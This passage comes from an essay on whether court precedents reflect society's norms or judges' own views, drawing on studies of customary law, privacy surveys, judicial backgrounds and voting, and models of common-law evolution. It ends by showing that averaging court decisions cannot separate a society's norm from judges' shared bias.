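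Kadens has also suggested why lawyers misdescribe customs. Her *Custom's Past* (2016) traces the problem to the twelfth century, when formal legal study began in Europe. Ever since, people trained in law have expected every binding rule to look like a rule in a statute book or a judgment. Her *Convergence and the Colonization of Custom in Pre-modern Europe* (2019) argues that such men could no longer think of custom in the traditional way and rewrote it to fit the framework of Roman law. A loose practice with room for bargaining could become a fixed rule, even when the lawyer who wrote it down wanted only to record it.

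### Customary law in colonial Africa

British officials in Africa faced this problem on a much larger scale. They governed much of the continent through chiefs and told courts to apply local customary law, except where they thought it contrary to justice or morality. To learn what the customs were, they usually asked chiefs and older men.

In *Law, Custom and Social Order* (1985), the historian Martin Chanock argued that much of the customary law that courts applied in what are now Malawi and Zambia was a product of the colonial period. Young men were leaving to earn their own wages in mines and towns, and older men were losing control over them and over women. In court, the older men described a strict traditional order in which wives and juniors owed them obedience and adultery deserved severe punishment. Colonial officials, who worried about the breakdown of marriage and wanted clear rules,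 were inclined to believe them. Courts came to apply rules to disputes that families had once settled by negotiation.

More cases would not have corrected this mistake, because the courts kept asking the same sort of people. Each decision also reinforced the official version. A woman who lost her case under a supposed ancient custom had to live by it, and a later court could cite the decision as evidence that the custom existed.

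Other historians think that this account overstates the power of colonial governments. Thomas Spear argued in 2003 that officials could not simply invent traditions, since chiefs needed their people's cooperation and had to appeal to ideas that people already accepted. He may well be right that the official rules drew on real traditions, but Chanock's point does not require that officials invented them outright. Courts can badly distort a custom by recording only one side's version of it, even if everything in that version has some basis in the past.

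### How South Africa looks for living custom

South Africa's 1996 constitution requires courts to apply customary law where it is relevant, subject to the constitution itself. The Constitutional Court distinguishes official customary law, found in old codes, textbooks and precedents, from living customary law, which people actually follow. It treats the official version with caution.

In *Shilubana v Nwamitwa* (2008), South Africa's Constitutional Court had to decide who should lead the Valoyi, a community in the north of the country. When the chief died in 1968, his brother succeeded him because the chief's eldest child was a daughter and only men could be chiefs. In the late 1990s the royal family and other traditional authorities decided that the daughter should become chief. After the brother died, his son challenged the decision, and two lower courts ruled for him on the basis of past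 practice.

The Constitutional Court unanimously reversed them. It said that a court identifying a customary rule should consider both the community's traditions and its present practice, because communities have a right to change their own law. It declined to apply the older test, under which a custom must be long established and uniform, because a community that is changing its rule can never pass that test. It said judges should also weigh the need for certainty and the protection of people's rights.

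This approach solves one problem with relying on old records, but the court learned of the change from decisions by the community's leaders, not from a survey of ordinary Valoyi. Leaders can be ahead of public opinion as well as behind it. The change also suited the constitution's guarantee of equality, so the judges had a reason to welcome it whether or not most of the community did.

In *Mayelane v Ngwenyama* (2013), two women each claimed to be the wife of a man who had died. Mayelane had married him in 1984, and Ngwenyama said she had married him in 2008. Tsonga custom allowed a man more than one wife, but Mayelane argued that it required the first wife's consent and that nobody had asked for hers. After the hearing, the court asked for more evidence about the custom and received statements from traditional leaders, academic experts and people in polygamous marriages.

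The majority found that a husband had to tell his first wife about a planned marriage, but that witnesses disagreed about what followed if she objected. Mayelane's husband had not told her, so his second marriage was invalid. The majority also changed the custom to make the first wife's consent a condition of any later marriage, because the constitution protects women's equality and dignity. It applied that change only to future marriages. Other judges thought the original evidence had already proved that consent was required.

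Few judgments separate finding law from making it so clearly. Readers can see which part of the majority's opinion reports what witnesses said about Tsonga practice and which part the judges added, and they can check the first part against the evidence. They can also see that even judges with the same statements disagreed about what the custom was.

### What Americans expect to be private

American judges make claims about a far larger community when they decide whether the police have carried out a search. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Under a test from *Katz v. United States* (1967), police conduct counts as a search if it intrudes on an expectation of privacy that a person actually has and that "society is prepared to recognize as 'reasonable'". The police need no warrant for conduct that isn't a search.

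Judges could learn about society's expectations from surveys, but they rarely do. *The Role of Empirical Scholarship in Fourth Amendment Privacy Jurisprudence* (Scott-Hayward, Fradella and Eastwood, 2025) examined how lawyers' briefs and judges' opinions used research on privacy, and found that few courts had relied on it. An earlier study by Fradella looked at 338 federal cases of all kinds that mentioned social science. The court viewed the evidence negatively in 56.1% of them and positively in 41.5%.

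Christopher Slobogin and Joseph Schumacher asked the public in 1993. They had 217 people, many of them students, rate how intrusive they found fifty police methods, on a scale up to 100. Thirty years later Jacobi and Jaeger (2024), in *Katz's Imperfect Circle*, repeated fifteen of the scenarios with 118 American adults whom they recruited online. They chose methods on which the courts' position had not changed much since 1993. Some of the average ratings were:

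| What the police do | 1993 | 2023 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Search a bedroom | 85.2 | 87.3 |
| Look through bank records | 71.6 | 86.4 |
| Question someone on a public pavement for ten minutes | 69.5 | 46.4 |
| Go through rubbish in opaque bags | 45.0 | 57.7 |
| Stop drivers at a roadblock to look at the occupants | 37.1 | 59.5 |
| Inspect the outside of a car in public | 19.5 | 36.0 |

The Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that customers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their bank's records. Respondents in the newer survey rated searching those records almost as intrusive as searching a bedroom. The Court ruled the same in 1988 about rubbish that people leave out for collection, and respondents rated searching it in the middle of the intrusiveness scale.

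Ratings in the two surveys were closely related, with a correlation of 0.77 (1 would be a perfect match). Jacobi and Jaeger found no significant correlation between the newer ratings and the Supreme Court's decisions. That result is not conclusive, because with only fifteen scenarios a correlation has to be above about 0.5 to count as significant. Many ratings rose between the surveys, but the rise is hard to interpret because the two groups of people differed and the first group compared each method with a longer list. Searches of bank records are better evidence of a gap between the Court's decisions and people's views, because people in both surveys ranked them near the top.

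Chao and colleagues (2018), in *Why Courts Fail to Protect Privacy*, asked a larger sample of 1,200 people about eighteen police practices and tried to explain the gap between judges and the public. They suggest that one possible reason is that judges know what the search turned up. Typically, a defendant is asking the judge to exclude drugs or a gun that the police found, and the judge may struggle to imagine how the search would look to someone who had nothing to hide.

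A common objection to using surveys is that the public may expect only as much privacy as courts have already promised. If so, surveys would only tell judges what they had already said. Kugler and Strahilevitz, in *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity* (2017), tested this when the Supreme Court was about to decide *Riley v. California* (2014), a case about whether the police may search an arrested person's phone without a warrant. The Court unanimously ruled that they generally may not, and the decision was front-page news.

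They surveyed 700 people about two weeks before the decision, 751 a week after it, 1,399 a year later and 1,294 a year after that. Each person considered eight ways the police might search a phone. Before the decision, people thought on average that 66% of these searches needed a warrant. The figure rose to 72% just after the decision, but only among the roughly 40% who had heard of the case. It was back to 66% a year later and 65% the year after. People's views were much more stable than the objection assumes, though the surveys covered only one decision, which moved the law towards what most people already believed.

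The same article illustrates a different difficulty, which is that the wording of a survey question can change the result. Kugler and Strahilevitz report that people who expect privacy in the location records their phones generate outnumber those who don't by 1.57 to 1. They got that figure after removing wording that they thought biased the answers. With the original wording, the average answer was 2.88 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly on the side of not expecting privacy. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that people do have a reasonable expectation of privacy in such records. A judge who wanted to follow public opinion could have found a survey question to support either side.

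In an experiment with the same 118 people, Jacobi and Jaeger described cases in which the police obtained information stored by a new technology, and told participants what share of the public expected that information to be private. People who heard that a majority did, whether 51% or 89%, reported stronger expectations of privacy than those who heard 23%. This is another reason for caution, because if courts began to rely on polls and newspapers reported them, the polls might change the opinions they were meant to measure.

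### Is the privacy test about what people expect?

Defenders of the courts can reply that the surveys measure the wrong thing. The test protects *reasonable* expectations, and whether an expectation is reasonable depends partly on what people are entitled to expect. The Supreme Court gave an example in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). If the government announced on national television that the police would from now on enter any home without a warrant, people might stop expecting privacy at home. The Court said it would then have to ask the normative question of how much privacy the Constitution ought to protect. Otherwise the government could abolish the right by announcing that it would ignore it. A purely statistical test would also give an unpopular group little protection if most people did not mind the police searching its members.

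The reply is right that a high rating for intrusiveness does not settle whether a search should need a warrant, and that a court can depart from a poll without making a mistake. But accepting it means giving up the idea that the decisions report what society thinks. If judges are deciding how much privacy people ought to have, their rulings record their own views on that question.

Judges also make factual claims in these cases, and the reply does not apply to them. In *Smith* the Court had to decide whether the police needed a warrant to record the numbers a suspect dialled. It doubted that people in general expected those numbers to be private, because they know the phone company keeps records of them. Researchers can test this claim about what people know and expect. In the published version of their study, Jacobi and Jaeger argue that judges are likely to mistake their own expectations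 for society's, and that court decisions do not usually reflect what society expects.

### Conditions for an accurate report

Courts have reported norms most accurately when they asked a narrow question about a visible practice. A whaling crew's mark on a lance, for example, was hard to misread, and everyone in the business knew what it meant. Courts have a much harder time finding out what "society" expects of the police, because no witness can speak for the whole country, so a judge who wants a factual answer needs a good survey.

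A court's accuracy also depends on whom it hears from. In the eighteenth century Lord Mansfield called special juries of London merchants to learn how their trade worked. This was more reliable than guessing, but merchants are only one side of some disputes, as chiefs and elders were in colonial courts. The most convincing witnesses to a custom are people who accept it even though it works against their interests, like the Cape Cod finders who sent word to Provincetown. The Constitutional Court in *Mayelane* could place more weight on a duty to tell the first wife because people in different positions described it.

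Judges who say what evidence they used, and where they departed from it, make their reports easier to check. Most common-law judgments contain no such evidence, because the judges are not trying to prove a custom. The appeal judgment in *Marsh* is good evidence of the norm on that coast if the judges heard from beachcombers who had wanted marked piles but left them alone, but if the judges only read cases about foxes, it is evidence of what lawyers think about possession.

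## Whose views precedents record

If the appeal judges in *Marsh v Dunn* heard nothing from beachcombers, they must have relied on their training and their own sense of fairness, as most judges do when they settle a doubtful point. It therefore helps to know who the judges are and whether different judges would have decided differently.

### Judges in England and the United States

In April 2026 women held 40% of court judgeships in England and Wales, up from 28% ten years earlier. But they held only 30% in the High Court and above, where judges set most precedents, according to Legal Futures' *Little progress for Black lawyers and solicitors in race for bench* (2026), which summarises the official statistics. About 13% of all judges came from an ethnic minority, compared with 17% of people aged 25 to 74 and 11% of those aged 50 to 74, who are closer to most judges in age. A third of the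 judiciary were white men who used to be barristers, the specialist advocates from whom English judges have traditionally come.

Judges differ from the public more sharply in their schooling. New Law Journal's *Judging statistics show mixed bag on diversity progress* (2026) reports that 36% of court judges went to fee-paying schools. This figure covers only judges who chose to answer, and officials publish a category once 60% have done so, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Judicial diversity statistics 2026* (2026). *Elitist Britain 2025* (2025), an audit by the Sutton Trust, a social mobility charity, gives a more complete count for senior judges, meaning those in the High Court and above. The Law Gazette notes that the researchers traced the schools of 94% of these judges. Solicitors Journal's *Senior judiciary still dominated by elites* reports that the audit found 62%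 had gone to private schools, compared with 7% of the population.

In the United States, the president appoints federal judges for life with the Senate's consent. About 40% of the 831 active federal judges are women and about 17% are women of colour, according to Federal Judicial Center figures cited in Black Information Network's *Trump Appoints 27 Judges In Second Term, None Of Them Women Of Color* (2026). Brookings' *Paucity of vacancies slows Trump’s effort to reshape courts* (2026) reports that in January 2026, Democratic presidents had appointed 385 of the active trial judges and Republican presidents 259, while the appeal courts were close to evenly divided.

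Federal judges appointed by presidents of the two parties have similar credentials. Legalytics, in *Everything You Wanted to Know About Federal Judges*, found that Harvard and Yale supplied more judges than other law schools under presidents of both parties since Ronald Reagan. Reagan's appointees had held an average of 0.22 clerkships, which are competitive jobs for young lawyers assisting a judge. The average was 0.84 for Joe Biden's appointees and 0.99 for Donald Trump's. These figures exclude state courts, which decide most American common-law cases and whose judges must win elections in many states.

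The Open University's *Judicial decision making* says that lawmaking by unelected judges is more worrying when the judges aren't representative of the community. Still, a judge's background is weak evidence about any particular ruling. A judge who went to an expensive school may know what beachcombers think of people who take marked wood. A judiciary that matched the population in sex, race and schooling would still consist entirely of lawyers. If legal training changes how people think about fairness, recruiting judges from more varied backgrounds won't remove that difference between judges and the public.

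### How few disputes become precedents

Judges can only rule on the disputes that reach them, and very few disputes get far enough to produce a precedent.

| Court and period | Stage | Number |
|---|---|---:|
| County courts in England and Wales, 2025 | New claims | 1,938,000 |
| | Defended claims | 279,000 |
| | Trials | 54,000 |
| US federal trial courts, year to September 2025 | Civil cases that ended | 407,379 |
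| | Civil cases that reached trial | 1,681 |
| US regional federal appeal courts, same year | New appeals of all kinds | 41,824 |
| | Precedential opinions | 3,420 |
| US Supreme Court, 2024 term | Decisions in argued cases | 68 |

The Ministry of Justice's *Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly* (2026) reports that 93% of English county court judgments in 2025 were default judgments, which a claimant typically wins because the defendant did not respond. Many of these cases concern small debts. In the last quarter of the year, nearly half of the money claims were for less than £500, and three-quarters of the trials were small claims. The county courts received a record 571,250 claims between April and June 2026, according to Legal Futures' *Record number of claims lodged at the county court* (2026), but the Law Gazette (2026) reports only 12,000 trials in the same months. Even those trials create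 no binding precedents, because no other court has to follow a county court.

In the American federal courts, 0.4% of the civil cases that ended in the year to September 2025 had reached trial (U.S. Courts, *Table C-4*), down from 4.3% in 1990 (U.S. Courts, *Table 4.10*). Some of the other cases settled, but judges dismissed some and decided others from the documents, and such rulings can become precedents if someone appeals.

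An appeal usually produces no precedent either. The federal appeal courts left 85.9% of their decisions unpublished, from 61.9% in the First Circuit, in New England, to 92.2% in the Ninth, on the West Coast, according to U.S. Courts' *Table B-12*. Anyone can read most of these "unpublished" decisions online. But *Is Unpublished Unequal?* (Brown, Ford and colleagues, 2022) explains that they are not precedents and usually contain abbreviated reasoning. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* puts the number of opinions that did become precedents at 3,420.

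The judges who write the precedents also don't quite represent the court as a whole. The Black Information Network reports that the political scientist Rachael Hinkle found that women judges, and especially women of colour, more often write the unpublished opinions, which generally aren't binding precedent. A court can therefore become more diverse faster than the group of judges who write its precedents.

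The disputes that go furthest in the courts are unusual. In 1984 the American law professor George Priest and the economist Benjamin Klein argued that people settle when they can both predict the result, because a trial would only add lawyers' fees. If every lawyer on the coast had told Dunn that he would lose, he would probably have paid Marsh for her planks. The remaining cases are those in which the two sides disagree about their chances, often because the law or the facts could support either side. The law reports therefore cover far more of the law that is in doubt than of the law everyone agrees on.

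Money also affects which cases judges decide. In a 1974 article, the law professor Marc Galanter distinguished people who go to court once from "repeat players" such as insurers and landlords. An injured driver wants compensation, while the insurer also cares about the next thousand claims. It can therefore pay generously to settle cases that might set a precedent against it, and fight those that look likely to set a favourable one. Even neutral judges would then hear a selection of cases that favours the insurer.

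### Votes on the US Supreme Court

The realists expected judges' own views to matter most where the law leaves room for choice. The political scientists Jeffrey Segal and Harold Spaeth defended the boldest modern version of this claim, that US Supreme Court justices simply vote for the policies they prefer.

To test such a claim, researchers need a measure of a justice's views that doesn't come from the justice's votes. In 1989 Segal and Albert Cover scored how liberal or conservative each justice was, according to newspaper editorials published between nomination and confirmation. The scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the justices' later votes in civil liberties cases, so they predicted much of how the justices would vote in those cases.

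Segal and Spaeth then asked whether precedent restrained the justices. In *Majority Rule or Minority Will* (1999), they studied justices who had dissented from an important decision and later faced the same issue. A justice who thought precedent binding should have followed the decision despite disagreeing with it. The dissenters did so in only about 12% of their later votes.

That finding is striking, but it is an imperfect test of policy preference, because a justice who sincerely believes that the majority misread the Constitution has a legal reason to keep saying so. Blackstone, who thought a decision was only evidence of the law, would have understood that reason. The justices also choose their own cases, mostly hard ones on which lower courts have disagreed, and no higher court can reverse them. We can therefore learn little from these 68 or so cases a year about how a county judge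 with a full caseload treats binding precedent.

### When chance picks the judge

Many lower courts assign cases at random, which gives researchers something closer to an experiment. Over time, each judge in a courthouse should receive a similar mix of cases, so if one judge's results differ from her colleagues', the difference probably comes from the judge.

*Refugee Roulette* (2007), a study of American asylum cases by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, found that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants, while another in the same building granted it to 88%. This is an extreme example, because immigration judges work for the Justice Department rather than the independent courts, and asylum often depends on whether the judge believes a witness. But the cases were assigned to judges by chance, so differences between the cases are very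 unlikely to explain the gap.

Differences among federal judges are smaller. Alma Cohen and Crystal Yang (2019) linked more than half a million federal defendants to the judges who sentenced them. Compared with Democratic appointees in the same courthouse, Republican appointees gave Black defendants about three more months in prison relative to similar defendants of other races, and gave women about two fewer months relative to similar men. These gaps grew after the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory, which suggests that the mandatory guidelines had limited them.

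*Are Judges Political?* (2006), by Cass Sunstein and three co-authors, is more relevant to precedent than research on sentencing, because it covers more than 6,000 published decisions of federal appeal courts. These courts assign judges to panels of three more or less at random. In the politically contested areas chosen for the study, Democratic appointees voted for the liberal side 52% of the time and Republican appointees 40%. Appointees of both parties voted more liberally when they sat with two Democratic appointees. The study found no gap between the parties' appointees in criminal appeals.

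In an earlier study, Orley Ashenfelter, Theodore Eisenberg and Stewart Schwab (1995) collected the civil rights and prisoner cases filed in three federal trial courts over a year, including the great majority that never led to a published opinion. They found no evidence that Republican and Democratic appointees treated civil rights cases differently, though with 47 judges they might have missed a small effect. The two results are also compatible, because hard cases are overrepresented in published opinions. A judge's politics may noticeably affect the cases that become precedent while making little difference to a court's ordinary work.

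### What early citations reveal

Party is a crude measure of how a judge thinks. In *Early Career Citations Capture Judicial Idiosyncrasies and Predict Judgments*, Mahari and Lera (2024) tried a finer measure, the cases that judges cite. Their data cover 2,394 judges and 112,312 civil cases in the federal trial courts since 1880.

The researchers first checked whether courts had assigned cases by chance. They ran 18,355 tests of whether a judge had received an unusual share of some type of case, such as contract or prisoner cases, and only 0.7% showed a departure from chance. Plaintiffs won about a quarter of cases overall, but one judge ruled for them in 107 of 158 cases and another in 20 of 330. For nearly 40% of the judges, the plaintiffs' win rate differed from the average by a statistically significant amount, compared with about 10% expected by chance alone. Some of this variation reflects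 where and when the judges sat, since the average win rate differs between regions and has fallen over time.

For each judge, Mahari and Lera took the first tenth of the cases in their data and counted how often the judge had cited each of the most popular precedents. They compressed these counts into thirty numbers and trained a program to predict who would win the judge's later cases. They balanced the test so that plaintiffs won half the cases, which means guessing would be right 50% of the time. The program's most confident predictions were right more than 65% of the time, although it was given no information about what had happened between the parties.

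Judges who often cited two 1986 Supreme Court decisions, *Anderson v. Liberty Lobby* and *Celotex Corp. v. Catrett*, tended to rule against civil rights plaintiffs. Both decisions concern ending a case before trial, and scholars think they mainly help defendants. Judges who often cited *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody*, a 1975 decision that made it easier for workers to recover back pay for discrimination, tended to rule for plaintiffs. Llewellyn taught his students that a lawyer can choose between respectable precedents, and these judges made that choice early in their careers and kept to it.

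The effect is modest for most judges. Among the 224 judges with enough later cases to test individually, the program did significantly better than chance for 22 and significantly worse for two. After correcting for the number of tests, Mahari and Lera estimate that 6–8% of judges made predictable decisions overall. In their view, these judges probably rely on things that should not matter. That may be too harsh, because a judge who reads the rules on ending cases early more strictly than her colleagues do has a legal opinion, which might be correct. They also warn that a judge's citations partly reflect her court, since courts in different regions follow different precedents.

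### Two weeks of economics

Most of these studies compare judges with one another, but *Ideas Have Consequences* (Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu, 2022) compares the same judges at different times.

From 1976 to 1999 the law professor Henry Manne ran an economics course for federal judges, with money from companies and conservative foundations. The course lasted about two weeks, and its teachers included well-known economists. Almost half of the federal judiciary attended. Judges appointed by both parties applied, the course usually had more applicants than places, and Manne admitted judges in the order they applied. This makes it less likely that only judges who already agreed with him took part.

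Ash, Chen and Naidu used the published opinions of the federal appeal courts and about a million criminal sentences from the trial courts. After attending an economics course, judges used more of the language of economics in their opinions, ruled against regulatory agencies more often and took a more relaxed view of antitrust law, which limits monopolies and cartels. They also gave longer criminal sentences, perhaps because the course had taught them to think of punishment as a way to deter crime. Judges chose whether and when to apply, so this isn't a true experiment. But because the study follows the same judges over time, fixed differences between them, such as party or schooling, cannot explain the change.

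This finding is the hardest one about judges' preferences to reconcile with the view that precedent records the community's norms. No legislature had changed the law, and there is no reason to think the public had changed its mind about monopolies during those two weeks. The judges had learned a new way to think about old rules, and they used it in later opinions that entered the law reports. The new decisions were not necessarily worse, since economics may have helped some judges see the effects of a rule that they had previously misunderstood.

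### When judges agree

Judges agree far more often than these studies might suggest. In the federal appeal courts, fewer than 10% of published decisions have a dissent. Even on the Supreme Court, which takes the hardest cases, the justices were unanimous in between 30% and 50% of argued cases in the terms that began from 2021 to 2024. If judges merely voted for the policies they liked, appointees of rival presidents would disagree more often.

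Unanimous decisions somewhat overstate how much judges agree, because writing a dissent takes time and annoys colleagues. A judge who mildly disagrees in a dull case may sign the majority's opinion anyway. Better evidence comes from an experiment by Dan Kahan and five co-authors, *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (2016). They gave short legal problems to 253 sitting judges, and to lawyers, law students and members of the public, and measured everyone's cultural outlook, such as how far they favoured equality over hierarchy.

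One problem asked whether people who left reusable water containers in the desert had broken a law against littering. In some versions the containers were for migrants crossing the border illegally, and in others they were not. This is irrelevant to whether a container is litter, but it greatly affected the public's answers. People tended to read the statute in favour of whichever side their cultural group sympathised with. Judges with opposed outlooks mostly gave the same answer, whoever the containers were for. Lawyers did nearly as well as judges, and students fell between lawyers and the public.

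The same judges were as divided as the public over how dangerous climate change and marijuana legalisation were, so judges are not generally more detached than other people. Kahan and his co-authors concluded that legal training gives judges a specific skill, which they called "situation sense", Llewellyn's phrase for an experienced judge's feel for a type of case. The problems were short, nobody's money or freedom depended on the answers, and both statutes were fairly ordinary. The experiment is therefore good evidence about routine interpretation but weaker evidence about the constitutional cases that Segal and Spaeth studied.

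None of this shows that judges agree with the public. In the experiment, they agreed with one another on questions that split everyone else, as one would expect if they were applying a professional custom. A profession can also be unanimous about something most people reject.

Random assignment can't detect that kind of disagreement. Suppose every judge in a courthouse favours landlords a little more than the public does. Tenants will get the same treatment whichever judge they get, the judges will rarely dissent, and a study of differences between judges won't reveal the problem. This is a shared bias, a difference from public judgment that judges have in common, and averaging their decisions does not remove it. Researchers have to compare judges with people who are not judges to find it.

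### Judges and public opinion

Stephen Jessee, Neil Malhotra and Maya Sen (2022) made such a comparison for the US Supreme Court. In 2010, 2020 and 2021, they asked samples of Americans how they would decide the policy questions in cases then before the Court. They then placed the answers and the justices' votes on one scale from liberal to conservative. The Court had been quite close to the average American. After 2020, when Justice Amy Coney Barrett replaced Ruth Bader Ginsburg, it was more conservative than most Americans and close to the typical Republican.

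The public's views had changed much less than the Court's, so one new justice accounted for most of the gap between them. Anyone who used the Court's decisions to estimate American opinion would have been roughly right in 2010 and wrong in 2021, more because of when a justice died than because of changes in public opinion.

Later polls about particular rulings are more mixed, and show that the public can agree with a conservative court on one issue but not another. In Marquette Law School's national surveys since 2022, roughly two-thirds of adults have opposed the decision that ended the constitutional right to abortion, but a clear majority have approved of the 2023 decision against considering race in university admissions. Answers also depend on how questions are worded, as the surveys about phone location records showed, and few respondents will have read the legal arguments.

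These are constitutional disputes that made the news. Pollsters rarely ask about the ordinary common law of contracts or negligence, and most people have no opinion about the rule against perpetuities. Criminal law is an exception. In *Justice, Liability, and Blame* (1995), the lawyer Paul Robinson and the psychologist John Darley asked ordinary people to assign punishments in short invented cases and compared the answers with the Model Penal Code, which leading American lawyers had drafted for state legislatures to adopt. The answers matched the code on many points. But the code treats most attempted crimes as seriously as completed ones, on the ground that a gunman who misses is as dangerous as one who hits. The participants thought the gunman who missed deserved considerably less punishment.

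The code records what a group of lawyers concluded, not what the participants believed, although the lawyers' argument is good and people might accept it if they heard it. The traditional common law, which usually punished attempts more lightly, was closer to the public's view than the reformers' code was.

### Did American judges favour industry?

In *The Transformation of American Law, 1780–1860* (1977), the historian Morton Horwitz argued that American judges of the 1780s still thought of the common law as a body of fixed custom. By about 1820, he wrote, they were using it to promote economic growth in ways that harmed farmers, workers and consumers.

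Water was one of Horwitz's main examples. Under the older law, a landowner on a river could expect its natural flow to reach him largely unchanged. In *Palmer v. Mulligan* (1805), the New York court that decided the fox case refused damages to mill owners who complained about a new dam just upstream. Horwitz saw the decision as the start of a change in which courts let people interfere with their neighbours' water if the new use was productive enough.

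Horwitz made a similar argument about accidents. He thought that a person who directly injured someone else had once generally had to pay, even if they had been careful. As railways and factories spread, judges began to require proof of negligence, so people injured by a carefully run railway bore the loss themselves. In Massachusetts in 1842, an engine driver named Farwell lost a hand because another employee had set a switch wrongly. The state's highest court ruled that a worker could not sue his employer for a fellow worker's carelessness. Horwitz regarded such rules as a subsidy to industry that, unlike a tax, no voter had approved. By his account, judges went back to describing the law as fixed and neutral once the new rules were established, in the middle of the century.

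If Horwitz is right, American precedents from this period record the economic policy of judges allied with merchants and manufacturers. But he chose the decisions that illustrated his story, and someone else might choose others. The law professor Gary Schwartz (1981), in *Tort Law and the Economy in Nineteenth-Century America*, tried to avoid this problem by reading all the reported nineteenth-century appeal decisions on accidents in New Hampshire and California.

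Schwartz found that courts did not protect industry. Judges held railways to a demanding standard of care, were slow to blame victims for their own injuries, and usually let juries decide whether the company had been careless. The main exception was injured workers, whom courts in both states treated much less generously than passengers or people at railway crossings. Schwartz also doubted that American law had ever made people pay for harm they had caused without fault. If it had not, the negligence rule took nothing away from victims.

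Schwartz has the better evidence on accidents, because he read every decision in his sample, including those that didn't support his argument. His sample covered only two states, though Horwitz also took many of his leading cases from two, New York and Massachusetts. Reported appeals also leave out anyone who settled with the railway for a small payment, and Schwartz did not examine cases about water or contracts. Horwitz had argued that courts once refused to enforce unfair contracts and later stopped asking whether a price was fair. Simpson, the historian who called the common law the property of "a caste of lawyers", replied in 1979 that the earlier courts had never policed prices in this way.

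Schwartz's results don't support the declaratory theory, however. He thought the judges were sympathetic to injured strangers and wary of large companies. These were the judges' own feelings, even if they were popular in New Hampshire, and the injured workers seem to have benefited less from them.

### Can litigation correct judges?

Even if individual judges choose badly, people harmed by a bad rule have a reason to challenge it. In 1977, two American scholars separately argued that these challenges could make the common law more efficient without anyone intending it. Efficiency here means keeping the total cost to everyone as low as possible.

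The economist Paul Rubin looked at what each side stands to gain. Suppose that sparks from a railway burn £100 of crops a year, and that the railway could prevent this with £60 of equipment a year. If the railway is not liable, the farmers lose £100, and they should be willing to spend more on changing the rule than the railway will spend on keeping it. If the railway is liable, it buys the equipment, and the farmers, who still have more at stake, now defend the rule. Over many lawsuits, the cheaper arrangement should tend to win.

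This depends on both sides expecting to face the problem again. A single farmer who loses £5 of hay won't pay for a test case that mostly helps his neighbours, while the railway will fight every claim. Rubin recognised that where only one side has a lasting interest in the rule, the law will gradually come to favour that side, whether or not the result is efficient. Galanter had the same worry about insurers.

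George Priest's version required even less of the parties and nothing of the judges. Inefficient rules cause larger losses, which lead to more lawsuits, so courts reconsider inefficient rules more often than efficient ones. Suppose that an inefficient rule comes before a court in one year out of five and an efficient rule in one year out of ten, and that the court chooses between the two by tossing a coin. Each year an inefficient rule has a 10% chance of being replaced by an efficient one, and an efficient rule has a 5% chance of being replaced by an inefficient one. In the long run the efficient rule will be in force two-thirds of the time.

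If the judges share a preference for the bad rule and choose it three times out of four, the good rule has a 5% chance each year of replacing the bad one, and the bad rule has a 7.5% chance of replacing the good one. The good rule is then in force only 40% of the time, though that is more than the 25% the judges would produce if people challenged both rules equally often. Robert Cooter and Lewis Kornhauser showed in 1980 that, in general, the law does not settle on the best rule without help from judges. It keeps moving between better and worse rules, each of which is in force for some share of the time.

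Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer (2007), in *The Evolution of Common Law*, modelled judges who have preferences and can distinguish a precedent they dislike but cannot discard it. In *Marsh*, a court that sympathised with gatherers held that a mark was enough. The later judge, who sympathised with people who find abandoned wood, had to accept this, so she added that the gatherer must not stay away too long. Both may have been pushing the law in the direction they preferred, but together they produced a rule that depends on two relevant facts instead of one, and their biases partly cancelled out.

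Gennaioli and Shleifer called this result the Cardozo theorem, after the judge who hoped that his colleagues' eccentricities would balance. On average the law improves as judges distinguish cases, even if every judge is biased. But it reaches full efficiency only under demanding conditions, one of which is that the biases differ. If every judge sympathises with gatherers, each new distinction will favour them a little too much, and further cases will make the rule more detailed without correcting it. In a companion paper they found that overruling works less well than distinguishing. A judge who replaces an old rule brings in her own bias without adding new information, so the law swings back and forth.

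Anthony Niblett, Richard Posner and Shleifer (2010) tested whether real courts behave like this in *The Evolution of a Legal Rule*. They studied the economic loss rule, which stops people from suing for negligence when they have lost money but suffered no injury or property damage. For example, a builder who loses money because of an architect's faulty plans must normally rely on a contract. Many economists like the rule because people in the building trade can agree in advance who will bear such losses. The rule is a fair test of the optimistic theories because the disputes are commercial and many of the parties expect to be in court again.

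Niblett, Posner and Shleifer read 461 decisions by state appeal courts in construction disputes from 1970 to 2005. The states did not converge on the rule or on a set of exceptions to it, and the law was still changing at the end of the period. Thirty-five years may be too short to see convergence, and a different rule might have settled. But the results also depended partly on which party had more economic power, as one would expect from Rubin's warning about one-sided stakes.

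## What a machine can learn from court decisions

Niblett, Posner and Shleifer read 461 decisions to trace the history of one rule. A computer program can process millions. Averaging across them could cancel out individual judges' quirks but not the errors judges share, so the result may differ from the judgment of the society they serve.

### One record, two explanations

Suppose that courts in the driftwood country start to reduce a gatherer's damages when she was careless, for instance because she left her pile unguarded on a crowded beach. In each case the judge decides what share of the loss she should bear. Most people in the country think that 40% is about right. Judges, who have spent their careers reading about careless people, would on average add 15 points. Judges also differ from one another, and the same judge may be harsher on Monday than on Friday. Each decision then has three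 parts:

decision = society's norm + shared bias + individual noise

Here the norm is 0.40 and the shared bias is 0.15. The noise averages zero and has a standard deviation of 0.20, so roughly two-thirds of the decisions fall between 0.35 and 0.75.

A program that averages 100 of these decisions will get a figure near 0.55. The standard error, which measures how far such an average typically falls from the true one, is 0.20 divided by the square root of 100, or 0.02. We can therefore be fairly confident that the judges' true average lies between 0.51 and 0.59. With 10,000 decisions, the standard error falls to 0.002 and the range narrows to about 0.546 to 0.554. This is an excellent estimate of what judges do, and it is useful to a lawyer who wants to predict the next case. As an estimate of what the public thinks, it is wrong by 0.15, and adding more decisions makes it look more certain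 without reducing that error.

In a neighbouring country, most people think that the careless gatherer should bear 55% of the loss, and the judges agree. The norm is 0.55 and the shared bias is zero. The two countries' court records have the same average and the same spread, so nobody can tell from the decisions alone which country they come from. The record depends only on the sum of the norm and the bias, and many different pairs add up to 0.55. A more powerful program does not help, because the record doesn't contain the information needed to separate the two.

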